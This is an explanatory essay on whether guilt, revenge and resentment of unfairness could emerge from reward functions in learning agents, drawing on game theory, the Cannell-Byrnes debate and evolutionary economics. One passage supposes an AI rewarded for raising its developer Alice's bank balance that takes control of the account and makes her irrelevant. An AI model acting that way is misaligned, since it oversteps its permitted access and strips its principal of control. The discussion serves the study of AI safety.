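# Whether guilt, revenge and fairness can arise from reward design in artificial agents

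## Social emotions, reward functions and the two levels of learning

Guilt, the desire for revenge and resentment of unfair treatment are social emotions, which arise from people's dealings with one another. They often lead people to give something up. People who have hurt a friend will pay to make amends, people who have been cheated may spend more on revenge than they lost, and many people offered an unfairly small share of a sum of money turn it down and get nothing.

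Artificial agents that learn by trial and error start with no social emotions. They have a reward function, a rule that gives them a numerical score from moment to moment, and they learn by trying to increase that score. The choice of rule strongly influences what an agent will try to get, so some rules might give it a motive like guilt or vengefulness. Such a motive might also arise without anyone writing it in. Natural selection produced these motives in humans without a designer, and a computer search that imitates selection might produce them in software.

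### What sets off each emotion, and what it makes an agent want

Comparing a person with a program requires definitions of emotions that don't depend on how they feel. *Social Emotions and Psychological Games*, by Chang and Smith, borrows a suitable scheme from appraisal theory, a school of psychology that treats an emotion as having an input and an output. The input is an appraisal of the situation (a friend expected my help and I didn't give it). The output is a readiness to act in a certain way. A motive, which is what the emotion makes an agent want, comes between the two.

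Guilt arises when one's own act has harmed someone or let them down. It makes an agent want to undo the harm or, if the agent foresees the harm, to avoid causing it. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, collect the behaviours that psychologists tie to guilt in humans: people who anticipate guilt refrain from the offence, and people who already feel it apologise, give gifts, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves. People who see this guilt in others punish less and forgive more.

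Researchers disagree about what triggers guilt. Chang and Smith attribute it to the belief that one has disappointed a partner's expectations. *Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) models a different kind, in which agents feel guilty for breaking their own moral standards, whatever anyone else expected of them. An agent that believes its victim expected nothing can feel only this second kind.

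Revenge is a response to harm that someone else does to oneself, one's kin or one's allies. The avenger wants the offender to be worse off and will accept a loss to make that happen. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) proposes that humans have an evolved system for revenge whose function is deterrence, because after retaliation the aggressor and any onlookers expect to gain less from exploiting the retaliator in future. This proposal concerns why the motive exists, and an avenger need not be thinking about deterrence.

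Resentment of unfairness arises when someone receives a smaller share of goods than they think they are due. It motivates them to correct the division, or at least to have no part in it, typically by refusing or protesting. In *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, O'Connor (2019) reports that economists debate whether people have an innate "taste for fairness" or merely follow social norms that call for equal shares. In her reading, most of them accept that some of it is innate. One ingredient, inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal outcomes as such), has a standard formula that experimenters can add to an artificial agent's reward.

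### Why a costly emotion might pay

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that social emotions help maintain reciprocal altruism, the practice of helping others at a cost to oneself when they are likely to return the help later. Pinker's lecture handout *Emotions about People, Part 1* matches such emotions with moves in a game. Anger corresponds to defecting after another player defects, and guilt to cooperating more to make up for one's own past cheating. As Ridley (1996) recounts Trivers's theory in *Virtue is a grace*, people are more likely to make amends out of guilt when others have learned of their cheating.

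The economist Robert Frank focused instead on the commitment problem in *Passions within Reason* (1988). This problem arises when a person would gain from being bound to a future action but will have no reason to carry it out when the time comes. Ridley retells two of Frank's examples. In the first, two friends consider opening a restaurant, one to cook and the other to keep the books. The cook could overstate the price of the food and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts, so two purely calculating people would never open it. Guilt solves this problem by making cheating unpleasant for the cheat. In the second, a farmer wants to keep a neighbour's cattle out of his wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth, so a neighbour who knows that the farmer weighs such things coolly has nothing to fear. Anger solves this problem because the neighbour expects a man known for his temper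 to sue even at a loss.

Guilt of this sort operates at the moment of temptation, even when nobody would ever find out. It also leads to acts that never benefit the person who does them, such as tipping in a restaurant they won't visit again. Frank claims that the disposition benefits a person over a lifetime, although some of the acts it causes don't. This requires other people to be able to recognise the disposition, so he emphasises blushing. A blush may reveal a lie today, but others can trust a person who is known to blush. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) reject Frank's formal game-theoretic model and ask how much of his theory, if any, holds without it.

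An earlier article by Frank (1987), *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. In economics, a utility function scores how much an agent values each outcome. If "utility function" is replaced with "reward function", Frank's question is the one a designer of learning agents faces.

### Reward, fitness and the two loops

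Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying things and receiving scores. Its terms apply reasonably well to a foraging animal. The state is the animal's situation, including how empty its stomach is and what lies within reach. An action is something it can do, such as eating a berry or walking on. The reward is the score that follows, here the pleasure of eating when hungry or the discomfort of an empty stomach. The policy is the rule, usually implicit, that links states to actions. Learning changes the policy to increase total reward, including future reward. An animal rewarded only by food can therefore learn to leave a neighbour's food alone if taking it today leads to a fight and an empty stomach tomorrow.

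An animal's fitness is roughly the number of its offspring that survive. Unlike reward, fitness gives the animal no running signal, and hunger serves as a proxy for it. Acting on hunger usually increases fitness, since animals that eat when they need food tend to live longer and breed more. But reward and fitness can diverge. For example, an artificial sweetener provides the reward of sugar without the energy.

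Learning therefore happens at two levels, one inside the other. The inner loop is learning within a single lifetime, guided by the reward function the animal was born with. The outer loop runs over generations. Animals inherit differences in what they find rewarding, and one born without hunger could be an excellent learner and still starve because it learned to pursue other rewards, such as sleeping in the shade. Its reward function would die out, while those that include hunger would spread. In software, designers can run the outer loop deliberately, as a search that tries many reward functions, lets an agent learn under each, scores the trained agents on a measure of fitness the designer has chosen, and keeps the functions whose agents did best. Researchers call finding the best such function the optimal reward problem.

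A social drive is an innate source of reward or displeasure that depends on other agents, such as displeasure at a friend's pain. Social drives that no programmer wrote would have to arise in the outer loop. For example, agents with a built-in dislike of cheating would have to end up fitter than agents without one. For humans, O'Connor counts cultural evolution as a third process between the two levels of learning. Culture affects what people feel guilty about, and punishment within a culture helps make guilt advantageous.

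### Acting guilty, having the motive, feeling it

If an agent cheats a partner, then hands over some of its winnings and stops cheating, one might make three claims about it. The weakest is that it behaves as if it felt guilt. A stronger claim is that it has a motive that works like guilt, an internal state triggered by harm to others that makes the agent try to repair the harm. The strongest is that it feels guilt. Neither of the stronger claims follows from the one before it.

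Evolutionary models mostly concern the weakest claim. Rosenstock and O'Connor study a "guilt-prone" strategy that apologises after an accidental offence, but they say the strategy is a pattern of behaviour and does not represent an emotion. O'Connor explains that an organism's inner organisation affects its fitness only through what the organism does, so a model in which altruism succeeds can show that something causing altruism will spread, but not what that something is. This matters less for explaining the origins of human guilt, because we already know that humans have it. It is harder to predict what an outer-loop search will produce, because two reward functions that yield the same behaviour in training get the same fitness score, even though one of them may contain nothing resembling guilt.

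Evidence for a motive has to come from how behaviour changes with circumstances. Chang and Smith treat guilt as a penalty that an agent weighs against material gain, so the emotion need not trigger a fixed response. A machine that follows the rule "after defecting, apologise" will apologise however much it loses by doing so. An agent with a guilt-like motive should stop apologising when it would lose too much, and should switch to another form of repair if one is available that loses it less.

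Feelings are difficult to establish even in people. Chang and Smith describe a brain-scanning experiment with a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the receiver decides how much to return. When receivers returned enough to match what they thought the other player expected, activity rose in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions with a role in unpleasant emotion. Receivers also said that they would have felt guiltier had they returned less, and the insula response was larger in those who said so more strongly. But Chang and Smith point out that these two regions are active in about 40 per cent of all brain-imaging studies, so the scans alone cannot identify guilt. Artificial agents have no insula to scan, and experiments on learning agents provide evidence about their behaviour and motives but not about whether they feel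 guilt.

### The last-round test

A standard game shows how an experimenter can get from behaviour to motive. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that both Rosenstock and O'Connor and Gaudou and colleagues use, the first player's points are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

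An agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 2 each. This makes the game the simplest example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

Suppose the same pair plays exactly ten rounds, and both players know the number. The partner follows a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Agent A is rewarded only for points. Agent B's reward function also subtracts a guilt penalty of *g* points each time it defects on a partner who cooperated.

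If A defected in the ninth round, it would get 3 points, but the partner would retaliate in the tenth and leave it with 1, for a total of 4. If A waits, it gets 2 in the ninth round and can take 3 in the tenth, for a total of 5. A therefore cooperates in the ninth round, and in every earlier round for the same reason. In the tenth round the partner can no longer retaliate, so A defects and finishes with 21 points. If B's penalty is large enough, it cooperates in all ten rounds and finishes with 20 points, so an observer could not distinguish it from A until the tenth round.

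If its partner cooperates in the last round, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *g* by defecting, where *g* is the guilt penalty. Cooperating is therefore better when *g* is greater than 1, the point B would otherwise gain by defecting. If B is unsure of its partner and puts the chance of cooperation at *q*, cooperating brings 2*q* on average and defecting brings *q*(3 − *g*) + (1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *g* > 1/*q*. At even odds, the penalty has to exceed 2. If the partner is certain to defect, no penalty of this kind is large enough, because it applies only when B defects against a cooperator.

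Whether an agent cooperates also depends on how guilt is defined. Gaudou and colleagues measure guilt by how far an outcome falls short of the morally best one the player could have brought about, multiplied by the player's sensitivity to guilt. If the moral value of an outcome is the sum of both players' points, defecting on a cooperator lowers it from 4 to 3, and the player cooperates when sensitivity is above 1. If the moral value is the points of whoever is worse off, it drops from 2 to 0, and a sensitivity above one half is enough. Against a defector, cooperating still has the higher moral value by the sum, but defecting has the higher value by the worst-off standard. In the expectation-based model that Chang and Smith present, the penalty depends on how far the partner's points fall below what the partner expected. If a cooperating partner expected betrayal, the agent defects without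 guilt.

The test cannot detect a penalty smaller than 1, and an agent may keep cooperating out of habit if it cannot see the round number or has met too few last rounds to learn from them. B's cooperation at the end shows that something other than the threat of retaliation keeps it from defecting, but this could be sympathy with the partner or a dislike of unequal scores. To make a case for guilt in particular, an experimenter would also want to see whether an agent that does harm by accident gives up reward to repair it.

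The players must also know when the game will end. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's version, each round leads to another with a fixed probability, and at 0.95 a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Ignoring the accidental moves their model allows, an agent playing against a grim trigger can expect 40 points if it always cooperates and 22 if it defects from the start. Because the agent never knows which round is the last, fear of retaliation is enough to keep even a purely selfish agent cooperating, and it behaves just like a guilty one throughout.

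### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the usual way to study fairness and revenge. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew that would offer next to nothing.

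*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 60 to 70 per cent of responders in the ultimatum game reject unfair offers. Anger is one possible reason. In Chang and Smith's model of anger, a player who gets less than expected comes to count the other's gains as losses. Suppose the players are dividing 4 dollars, the responder expected 2, and the proposer offers 1. The model multiplies the responder's 1-dollar shortfall by the proposer's 3 dollars and by the responder's sensitivity to anger, then subtracts the result from the value of accepting. Refusal is worth zero, so it is the better choice if the sensitivity is above one third. A responder who had expected only 1 dollar would feel no anger and accept, whereas someone who simply dislikes unequal shares might refuse in both cases. Experimenters can therefore separate the two motives by changing what responders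 expect while keeping the offer the same. Chang and Smith cite an experiment of this type in which people accustomed to generous offers rejected middling ones more often than people accustomed to poor offers did.

Neither motive explains every refusal. In a variant called the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the larger share. Refusing therefore doesn't harm the proposer, and it makes the outcome more unequal. Yet 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers, and the rate was similar when the proposer would never find out. Frank's theory is consistent with this behaviour, since a person with a settled disposition to refuse insulting offers will sometimes refuse one when refusing achieves nothing.

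## The dispute over how many innate drives social emotions need

Agent B cooperated in the last round because its reward function contained a guilt penalty. Human guilt may work similarly, as a separate innate drive. Alternatively, people may acquire guilt as they grow up, from simpler ingredients such as concern for others and the ability to regret a choice. In that case, a designer who supplied those ingredients would get guilt without adding it to the reward function. If guilt is innate, the designer would have to know how it works or rely on an outer-loop search to find it.

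Two writers on AI and the brain, Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, argued about how many innate drives social emotions need in the comments under a January 2022 blog post, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022). The post discussed ways to forecast how advanced AI will behave. Steinhardt considered comparison with humans useful but likely to make people expect machines to be too human. A comment by Jon Garcia went further, suggesting that the goals of the first AIs with general intelligence might be as alien to us as those of a superintelligent spider. Cannell, the founder of a startup that runs a market for computing power, disagreed. He thought it mostly false that human values differ strangely from those of any practical learning agent. Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety and the brain's algorithms, disputed Cannell's view.

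### Two accounts of guilt and revenge

Byrnes listed guilt, revenge, the senses of fairness and justice, pride, affection, schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune) and several others, and claimed that all stem from innate reactions that the genome specifies. He pointed out that people seek revenge because they have a burning desire for it, not because they worked out earlier in life that it would be useful, and that some pursue it even when it ruins everything else they want. He also thought the items on his list matched the dispositions a person would need to thrive in a small, highly social group of hunter-gatherers. He could see no explanation for that match except specific, inherited drives.

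The point about revenge rules out deliberate calculation but not learning. A child might learn vengefulness through many small successes at getting its way, and later feel the desire intensely without remembering where it came from. Byrnes partly answers this in later writing, where he holds that a learned desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, so a desire for revenge that brought only losses should fade unless an innate reward sustains it.

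Cannell agreed that humans have innate emotional circuits but thought there were fewer of them. In his account a general learning system does most of the work, and what it seeks is empowerment, roughly the ability to affect what happens next. He measures this as the mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the future state of the world *S*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

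Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the future state, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. Suppose a child makes one of eight requests, each equally often, and a parent always grants the request. The outcome is uncertain by 3 bits beforehand and by 0 bits once the request is known, so the child has 3 bits of empowerment. If the parent ignores the child and does one of the eight things at random, knowing the request doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the child has no empowerment. A child that seeks empowerment will therefore try to win influence over its parents, and later over its friends. Cannell thinks this explains status-seeking without any innate drive for status.

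This measure doesn't depend on whether anyone is harmed, so Cannell adds altruism, which he describes as mixing other agents' values into one's own. In his account, guilt is the regret that an altruistic agent feels. He also counts anger as innate. It began as the "fight" half of the fight-or-flight response, and in humans it has acquired more complex triggers, such as injustice. He describes revenge as planning while angry, and says fairness and justice come from anger combined with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want.

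### Whether altruism and regret add up to guilt

The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate Cannell's account of guilt, though he gave no numbers himself. Suppose an agent values its own points plus *w* times its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting is worth 3, so the agent cooperates when *w* is above one half. If *w* is 0.8 and the agent defects by accident, it gets a value of 3 instead of 3.6, and we can call the difference of 0.6 its regret. If bad luck had taken the partner's points instead, the agent would have no regret, because it had no better action available. The regret therefore comes from the agent's own harmful act, as guilt should, even though the reward function has no term for guilt.

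Making amends is harder to derive. If the agent gives the partner one of its own points, it loses 1 and gains 0.8 from the partner's benefit, so it keeps the point. It will help only if the partner gains more than 1.25 points for each point it gives up. It would apply the same threshold to a partner who had lost points through bad luck, since regret doesn't change the value of its current options. Guilty people, by contrast, usually do more for someone they have harmed than for someone who was unlucky.

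An agent would do more for its victim if regret were itself unpleasant and repairing the harm relieved the regret. That adds another term to the reward function, one that looks much like an innate drive for guilt. An agent might also learn to make amends because doing so tends to bring forgiveness, but if that were its only reason, it would stop in a round it knew was the last.

### Competence without social emotions

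Byrnes also argued that a capable AI wouldn't need these drives. If someone wants an AI to invent a better solar cell, and doesn't care whether the AI could thrive among hunter-gatherers, a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness won't help it. As evidence, he cited the large differences in social drives between neurotypical people, sociopaths and people with autism, since all three groups include smart people who can accomplish difficult things.

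Cannell agreed that an AI could do without the anger and justice system, but thought designers should still give it something equivalent to empathy. Byrnes then asked how this fitted with Cannell's earlier claim that human values are much like those of any practical learning agent. Cannell had been using "values" for long-term goals such as saving the world or getting rich, which people learn mostly from their culture, and not for low-level drives. Both accepted that designers could build a powerful agent with no social drives, and thought it would be dangerous.

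Byrnes gave the example of a developer, Alice, who rewards an AI for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. No human has an innate drive to increase Alice's bank balance. Cannell expected a sufficiently capable AI of this kind to take control of the account and make Alice irrelevant. Byrnes agreed, but thought somebody might build one anyway.

The human evidence for Byrnes's argument has limits. A sociopath who becomes a successful engineer has other human drives and grew up among people with the usual social drives, so the case doesn't show that a person could become competent with no social drives at all. It does undermine the idea that intelligence brings such drives with it. Byrnes suggests distrusting any argument that AI will resemble us if it works for neurotypical people but not for psychopaths or people with autism.

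His argument also applies to tasks such as designing solar cells, where success doesn't depend on how other agents respond. If an outer-loop search scored agents on how they fared in repeated dealings with one another, a reputation for vengefulness could help an agent score well. Byrnes expected that AIs of similar power, trained together in a simulation where they could gain from trade, would develop some social instincts, though perhaps not human ones and perhaps only toward each other.

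### How far apart the two positions are

Byrnes (2022) revisited the disagreement in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies. He guessed that Cannell expected human social instincts to consist of something like 5 separate innate reactions, while Byrnes himself expected about 30. Both numbers are rough impressions. Byrnes also reported that Cannell found it reasonable that a full description of the human reward function might run to thousands of lines of simplified code.

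The two sides may not have been counting the same things. In the original exchange, Byrnes was open to the idea that one to three innate reactions produce the most important features of human social life, with some 500 others supplying details. But he doubted there was a simple unified theory. He believes, for example, that humans have a dedicated detector for eye contact and at least one dedicated circuit for disgust, and that disgust plays a part in social emotions.

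Cannell and Byrnes disagree more clearly about the drive for status. Cannell argues that infants try from the start to control whatever variables matter to them, including the positions of their limbs and their parents' beliefs, and so soon learn to seek status. Byrnes replies that infants can't realistically calculate what will empower them. He thinks evolution gave them simpler drives that roughly track empowerment. One is fear of heights, since a bad fall tends to reduce a person's options. Quickness to anger may be another, because it deters others, though for most angry people it's "just their personality".

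Byrnes gives further reasons to think the wish for admiration is innate in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of an online series on brain-like AI. One is that children crave respect very early, often when it brings them no visible benefit. He also says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for him. This example suggests that the wish doesn't come from conscious calculation, but it isn't decisive against Cannell's view, because people could learn in childhood that the admiration of prominent people is useful and then apply that lesson too broadly. The desire also varies between individuals, and some psychopaths seem to lack it almost completely. This variation fits an innate drive better, but people also differ widely in what they learn.

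### The grounding problem

Both men believe that some fixed circuits respond to other people, so both have to explain how a fixed circuit can respond to something a person has learned. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. You had to learn who Rita is, what her words mean and what they imply, so no gene can specify which of your neurons will represent that thought. Saying that the brain learns the connection is not enough, because learning needs a signal that indicates the right answer, and some circuit has to produce that signal.

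Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The learned concepts are like unlabelled symbols, and the innate circuits need a way to identify the ones that matter. A programmer writing a reward for a capable learning agent would have the same difficulty. The guilt penalty in the prisoner's dilemma was easy to write because the game records every defection, but in an agent that learns its concepts from experience, no variable is already labelled "my friend feels betrayed".

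Byrnes illustrates a possible solution with imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and then follows it. He proposes that a crude innate detector fires at anything roughly mother-like, and that this signal trains a second circuit to recognise in detail whatever the gosling is seeing. When the critical period ends, the training stops and the second circuit keeps its settings. Its output reaches innate circuits through a fixed connection, and these can reward the gosling for staying close. Because the first detector is so crude, a gosling separated from its mother may imprint on a boot or a box.

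Cannell has a similar proposal, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. In his account, simple innate circuits in older parts of the brain encode rough versions of concepts that newer parts will learn in detail. The rough and learned versions of a concept tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation lets the brain connect them. Byrnes thinks this is very much on the right track, so he and Cannell disagree about how many such connections there are, not how they form.

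Social emotions also require some access to what another person feels. Byrnes suggests that each person has a circuit that learns to predict when they are about to cringe, for example when someone punches them in the stomach. Seeing someone else get punched activates some of the same concepts, so the circuit sends a weaker version of the signal it would send if they were punched themselves. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary. It needn't lead to kindness, because an innate circuit can respond to the same signal in different ways. In envy, for example, a brief simulation of someone else's happiness produces displeasure.

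Simulating another's feelings can't by itself explain lasting concern for others. Some people have argued that any brain built like a mammal's automatically develops empathy, because another person's happiness resembles one's own closely enough to become rewarding too. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to attach different feelings to situations that are only partly alike. An animal might at first expect some reward when it sees a neighbour eat, but it would stop expecting any after its own stomach stayed empty enough times. For the concern to last, an innate circuit has to turn the simulated feeling into actual reward or displeasure. The same kind of learning might also weaken the simulation that this circuit depends on. Byrnes acknowledges that the mechanism has unresolved difficulties but thinks they can be solved.

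### Four rewards from one circuit

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, builds on these ideas with a hypothetical "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It responds to another person's simulated feelings in a way that depends on two conditions. One is a friend-or-enemy parameter, an innate setting that registers whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. The other is whether that person is thinking about oneself. Together they give four kinds of reward:

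| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy Reward: pleasure at their pleasure, displeasure at their distress | Approval Reward: pleasure when they feel good about oneself, displeasure when they feel bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure at their suffering, displeasure at their happiness | Provocation Reward: a motive to pick fights with them |

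Byrnes treats the friend-or-enemy parameter as a number that can be positive or negative, with a qualitative change at zero. He models it on hunger, which one group of neurons promotes and a neighbouring group suppresses. Each group inhibits the other, so an animal can be more or less hungry but can't be fully hungry and fully sated at once. On this view, a "frenemy" is someone who rapidly alternates between seeming like a friend and seeming like an enemy, depending on which things about them one thinks of. The scheme is still a hypothesis, because Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would carry the parameter.

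Byrnes proposes that the bodily arousal a person feels on seeing someone else multiplies their sympathy, so they react less to the suffering of someone who seems unimportant.

People can get these rewards from thought alone. In Byrnes's example, the genome can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that a person only believes is nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. He therefore places a learned predictor before the point where the brain issues reward, so that the belief itself causes displeasure. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment likewise gets the reward at that moment.

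The proposal brings Byrnes's position closer to Cannell's. In 2022 Byrnes expected about 30 innate social reactions, but he now attributes compassion, spite, blame-avoidance and much of status-seeking and norm-following to one circuit. He finds this elegant but says there was no particular reason to expect it, since the same behaviours could have come from two, three or seven circuits. He still proposes separate circuits for play, love, lust, loneliness and the drive to feel feared, among others. Even the shared circuit is specialised machinery that a general learner wouldn't acquire by pursuing empowerment.

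### Following guilt and revenge through the scheme

Suppose a woman forgets to collect a friend from hospital. Most of the following explanation comes from Byrnes. When she thinks about her friend, she briefly simulates his disappointment. Because he counts as a friend and the disappointment is about her, the circuit produces the displeasure side of Approval Reward. Byrnes reports that his own guilt is strongest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being disappointed in him. Since imagining the disappointment is enough, she could feel guilty before her friend says anything. If she also pictures him waiting in the cold, Sympathy Reward adds displeasure at his distress.

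The step from there to making amends is an inference. She would have learned that apologies and favours improve what a friend feels about her, so they would reduce the displeasure. Unlike the altruistic agent in the prisoner's dilemma, she has an extra reason to help her own victim, because the friend she let down is the one who thinks badly of her. However, the circuit doesn't register that she caused the harm. If a friend blamed her wrongly, she would feel the same displeasure and have reason to placate him. Many people feel something like guilt when others accuse them falsely, so this may be a strength of the scheme, but it also means the circuit alone doesn't distinguish guilt from distress at disapproval.

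When someone breaks a private standard that no friend shares, the scheme has to assume that the person imagines an observer who would disapprove. Byrnes does think people imagine such observers constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that pride is the pleasant version of this habit.

Some ways of reducing guilt also don't help the victim. Byrnes points out that someone pained by a friend's suffering can relieve that pain by looking away, persuading themselves that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as unimportant or even as an enemy. The last would presumably relieve guilt too. If the woman decided that her friend had always been selfish, his disappointment would stop hurting her.

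The enemy row of the table applies to revenge. Byrnes supposes that when someone makes another person's life worse, the friend-or-enemy parameter moves towards enemy. The offender's suffering then becomes rewarding in itself, and so does a fight with the offender. It is reasonable to infer that someone will give up money or safety for this if the reward is large enough. Provocation Reward might also explain why avengers often want their victims to know who is responsible, though Byrnes doesn't draw that conclusion in describing the four rewards.

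The scheme lacks a rule for when an offence turns a friend into an enemy, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked that mechanism out in detail. Much of what distinguishes revenge from general hostility depends on it, including whether an accident counts as an offence and whether an avenger is satisfied after having retaliated in equal measure. Cannell derives revenge from anger and planning but takes the injustice that triggers the anger as given. Both accounts need an innate or learned way to recognise a wrong, but neither specifies one.

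The explanation of resentment at unfair shares is even less developed. None of the four rewards compares one person's share with another's. Coming to see the proposer as an enemy would give a responder in the ultimatum game a motive to refuse, because refusing leaves the proposer with nothing. But this motive wouldn't explain refusals in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps the money. The envy circuit that Byrnes sketched earlier, in which an unhappy person is displeased by someone else's happiness, is closer to inequity aversion. It would explain aversion to having less than others, but not aversion to having more.

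### How punishment for breaking norms could begin

A reader of Byrnes's follow-up post on Approval Reward objected that Approval Reward explains why someone would be honest if people approve of honesty, but not why anyone would punish a liar. Punishing liars brings approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they will do so only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished a norm-breaker, nobody would expect approval for doing so, so nobody would start. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

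Byrnes replied with an account in two steps. At first, people come into conflict for ordinary reasons that involve no norm. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see Beth as more of an enemy, gets angry and tries to punish her. Then, after seeing many such episodes, everyone learns that people get angry at those who do things they consider bad.

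Anger can then signal shared taste. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris likes something, such as honesty or baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry at Ella for doing the opposite, Doris will infer that Carol shares her taste. Carol expects this, so the prospect of attacking Ella brings her Approval Reward. She may work herself up into real anger or just act angry.

The reader found this plausible as long as Byrnes could explain how the friend-or-enemy parameter changes. The reply answers the objection, because the first punishments no longer depend on approval. But the explanation is still missing, and it now matters more because both revenge and norm enforcement start with a change in that parameter.

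### What the two views predict

A search over reward functions could help separate the two accounts, although neither man proposed these tests. On Cannell's view, a search that found curiosity, empowerment and concern for others should produce agents that act guilty without any reward term specific to guilt. An experimenter could let such an agent accidentally harm a partner, then compare how much it gives up to help that partner with how much it gives up to help one harmed by bad luck. If it gives up more for its own victim, even in a round it knows is the last, Cannell's simpler ingredients are sufficient. On Byrnes's view, this extra help would require a reward that responds to what the victim feels about the agent. A search that scored agents only on solitary tasks should find no social drives, since nothing would favour them.

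The views also differ on which combinations of traits should occur in people. If guilt is regret plus altruism, anyone with both should feel guilty after harming someone. If it depends mainly on Approval Reward, someone could be distressed by others' pain and capable of regret, yet feel little guilt because other people's opinions don't matter to them. A person who cares about others' opinions but feels no guilt would be hard for Byrnes to explain. One of his readers reported having essentially no guilt or empathic concern but being extremely sensitive to what others think. Byrnes guessed that the reader might have guilt without recognising it, since the reader also described difficulty in identifying emotions. A single self-report can't settle this, and clinical studies of psychopathy and autism provide better evidence.

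Cannell expects an AI with a general learning system to absorb human values from data about human experience. By values he means long-term goals, and he still thinks designers will need to build in something like empathy. Byrnes notes that some sociopaths understand honour very well and don't find it motivating, so on his view an agent could likewise learn everything people have written about guilt without acquiring the motive. Others argue that culture supplies the emotions themselves. Byrnes's claim that unrewarded desires fade applies to brains, which never stop learning. A language model whose training has ended could keep apologising indefinitely, because no further learning would remove the habit. If developers kept training it with a reward that didn't depend on how it treated others, his view implies that the apologies would gradually disappear unless they helped it earn that reward.

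## Evolutionary theory: when selection favours a taste for revenge or fairness

Byrnes and Cannell argued about how many social drives evolution built into people. Economists have studied the separate question of when such a drive would spread. Since the early 1990s, they have calculated whether agents that want revenge, or resent unfair treatment, leave more descendants than agents that care only about their own gain. The answer depends mostly on what others can learn about an agent before dealing with it, and on who deals with whom.

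### The indirect evolutionary approach

Evolutionary game theory usually treats animals as programmed to make particular moves, and selection acts on those moves. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explain Reciprocal Behavior in a Simple Strategic Game* (Güth and Yaari, 1992) applies selection to preferences instead. Its agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, given what they know about the other players, but their reproductive success depends only on material payoffs, such as food or money. A taste for revenge affects an agent's choices, but the enjoyment itself doesn't give the agent more offspring. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach because selection affects behaviour only through preferences.

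An outer-loop search over reward functions has the same structure. Preferences correspond to the reward function, material payoffs to fitness, the agents' choices to the inner loop, and selection to the outer loop. The main difference is that economists usually assume agents already play a Nash equilibrium under their own preferences, instead of modelling how they learn to. In such an equilibrium, no agent could satisfy its preferences better by changing only its own action. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives conditions under which agents that keep adjusting to each other's last move will reach such an equilibrium, but learning agents in a more complicated world may not.

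DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call this restriction artificial. An agent could follow a fixed rule, such as "always fight", whatever its preferences. If selection can also choose among fixed rules, the case for unselfish preferences weakens. They argue that preferences regain their advantage when selection penalises complicated strategies and agents face many different games, because a single preference can then replace a long list of rules.

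### Revenge in an entry game

Suppose a shop (the incumbent) has a street to itself, and a rival (the entrant) is deciding whether to open next door. If the entrant opens, the incumbent can tolerate it or start a price war.

| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 1 | 3 |
| **Entrant comes in, incumbent tolerates it** | 2 | 2 |
| **Entrant comes in, incumbent fights** | 0 | 1 |

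An incumbent that cares only about these payoffs will tolerate the entrant, since 2 is more than 1. If its reward function also includes a revenge bonus *r* for fighting an entrant, fighting is worth 1 + *r* to it, so it fights if *r* is greater than 1. The bonus doesn't count towards fitness.

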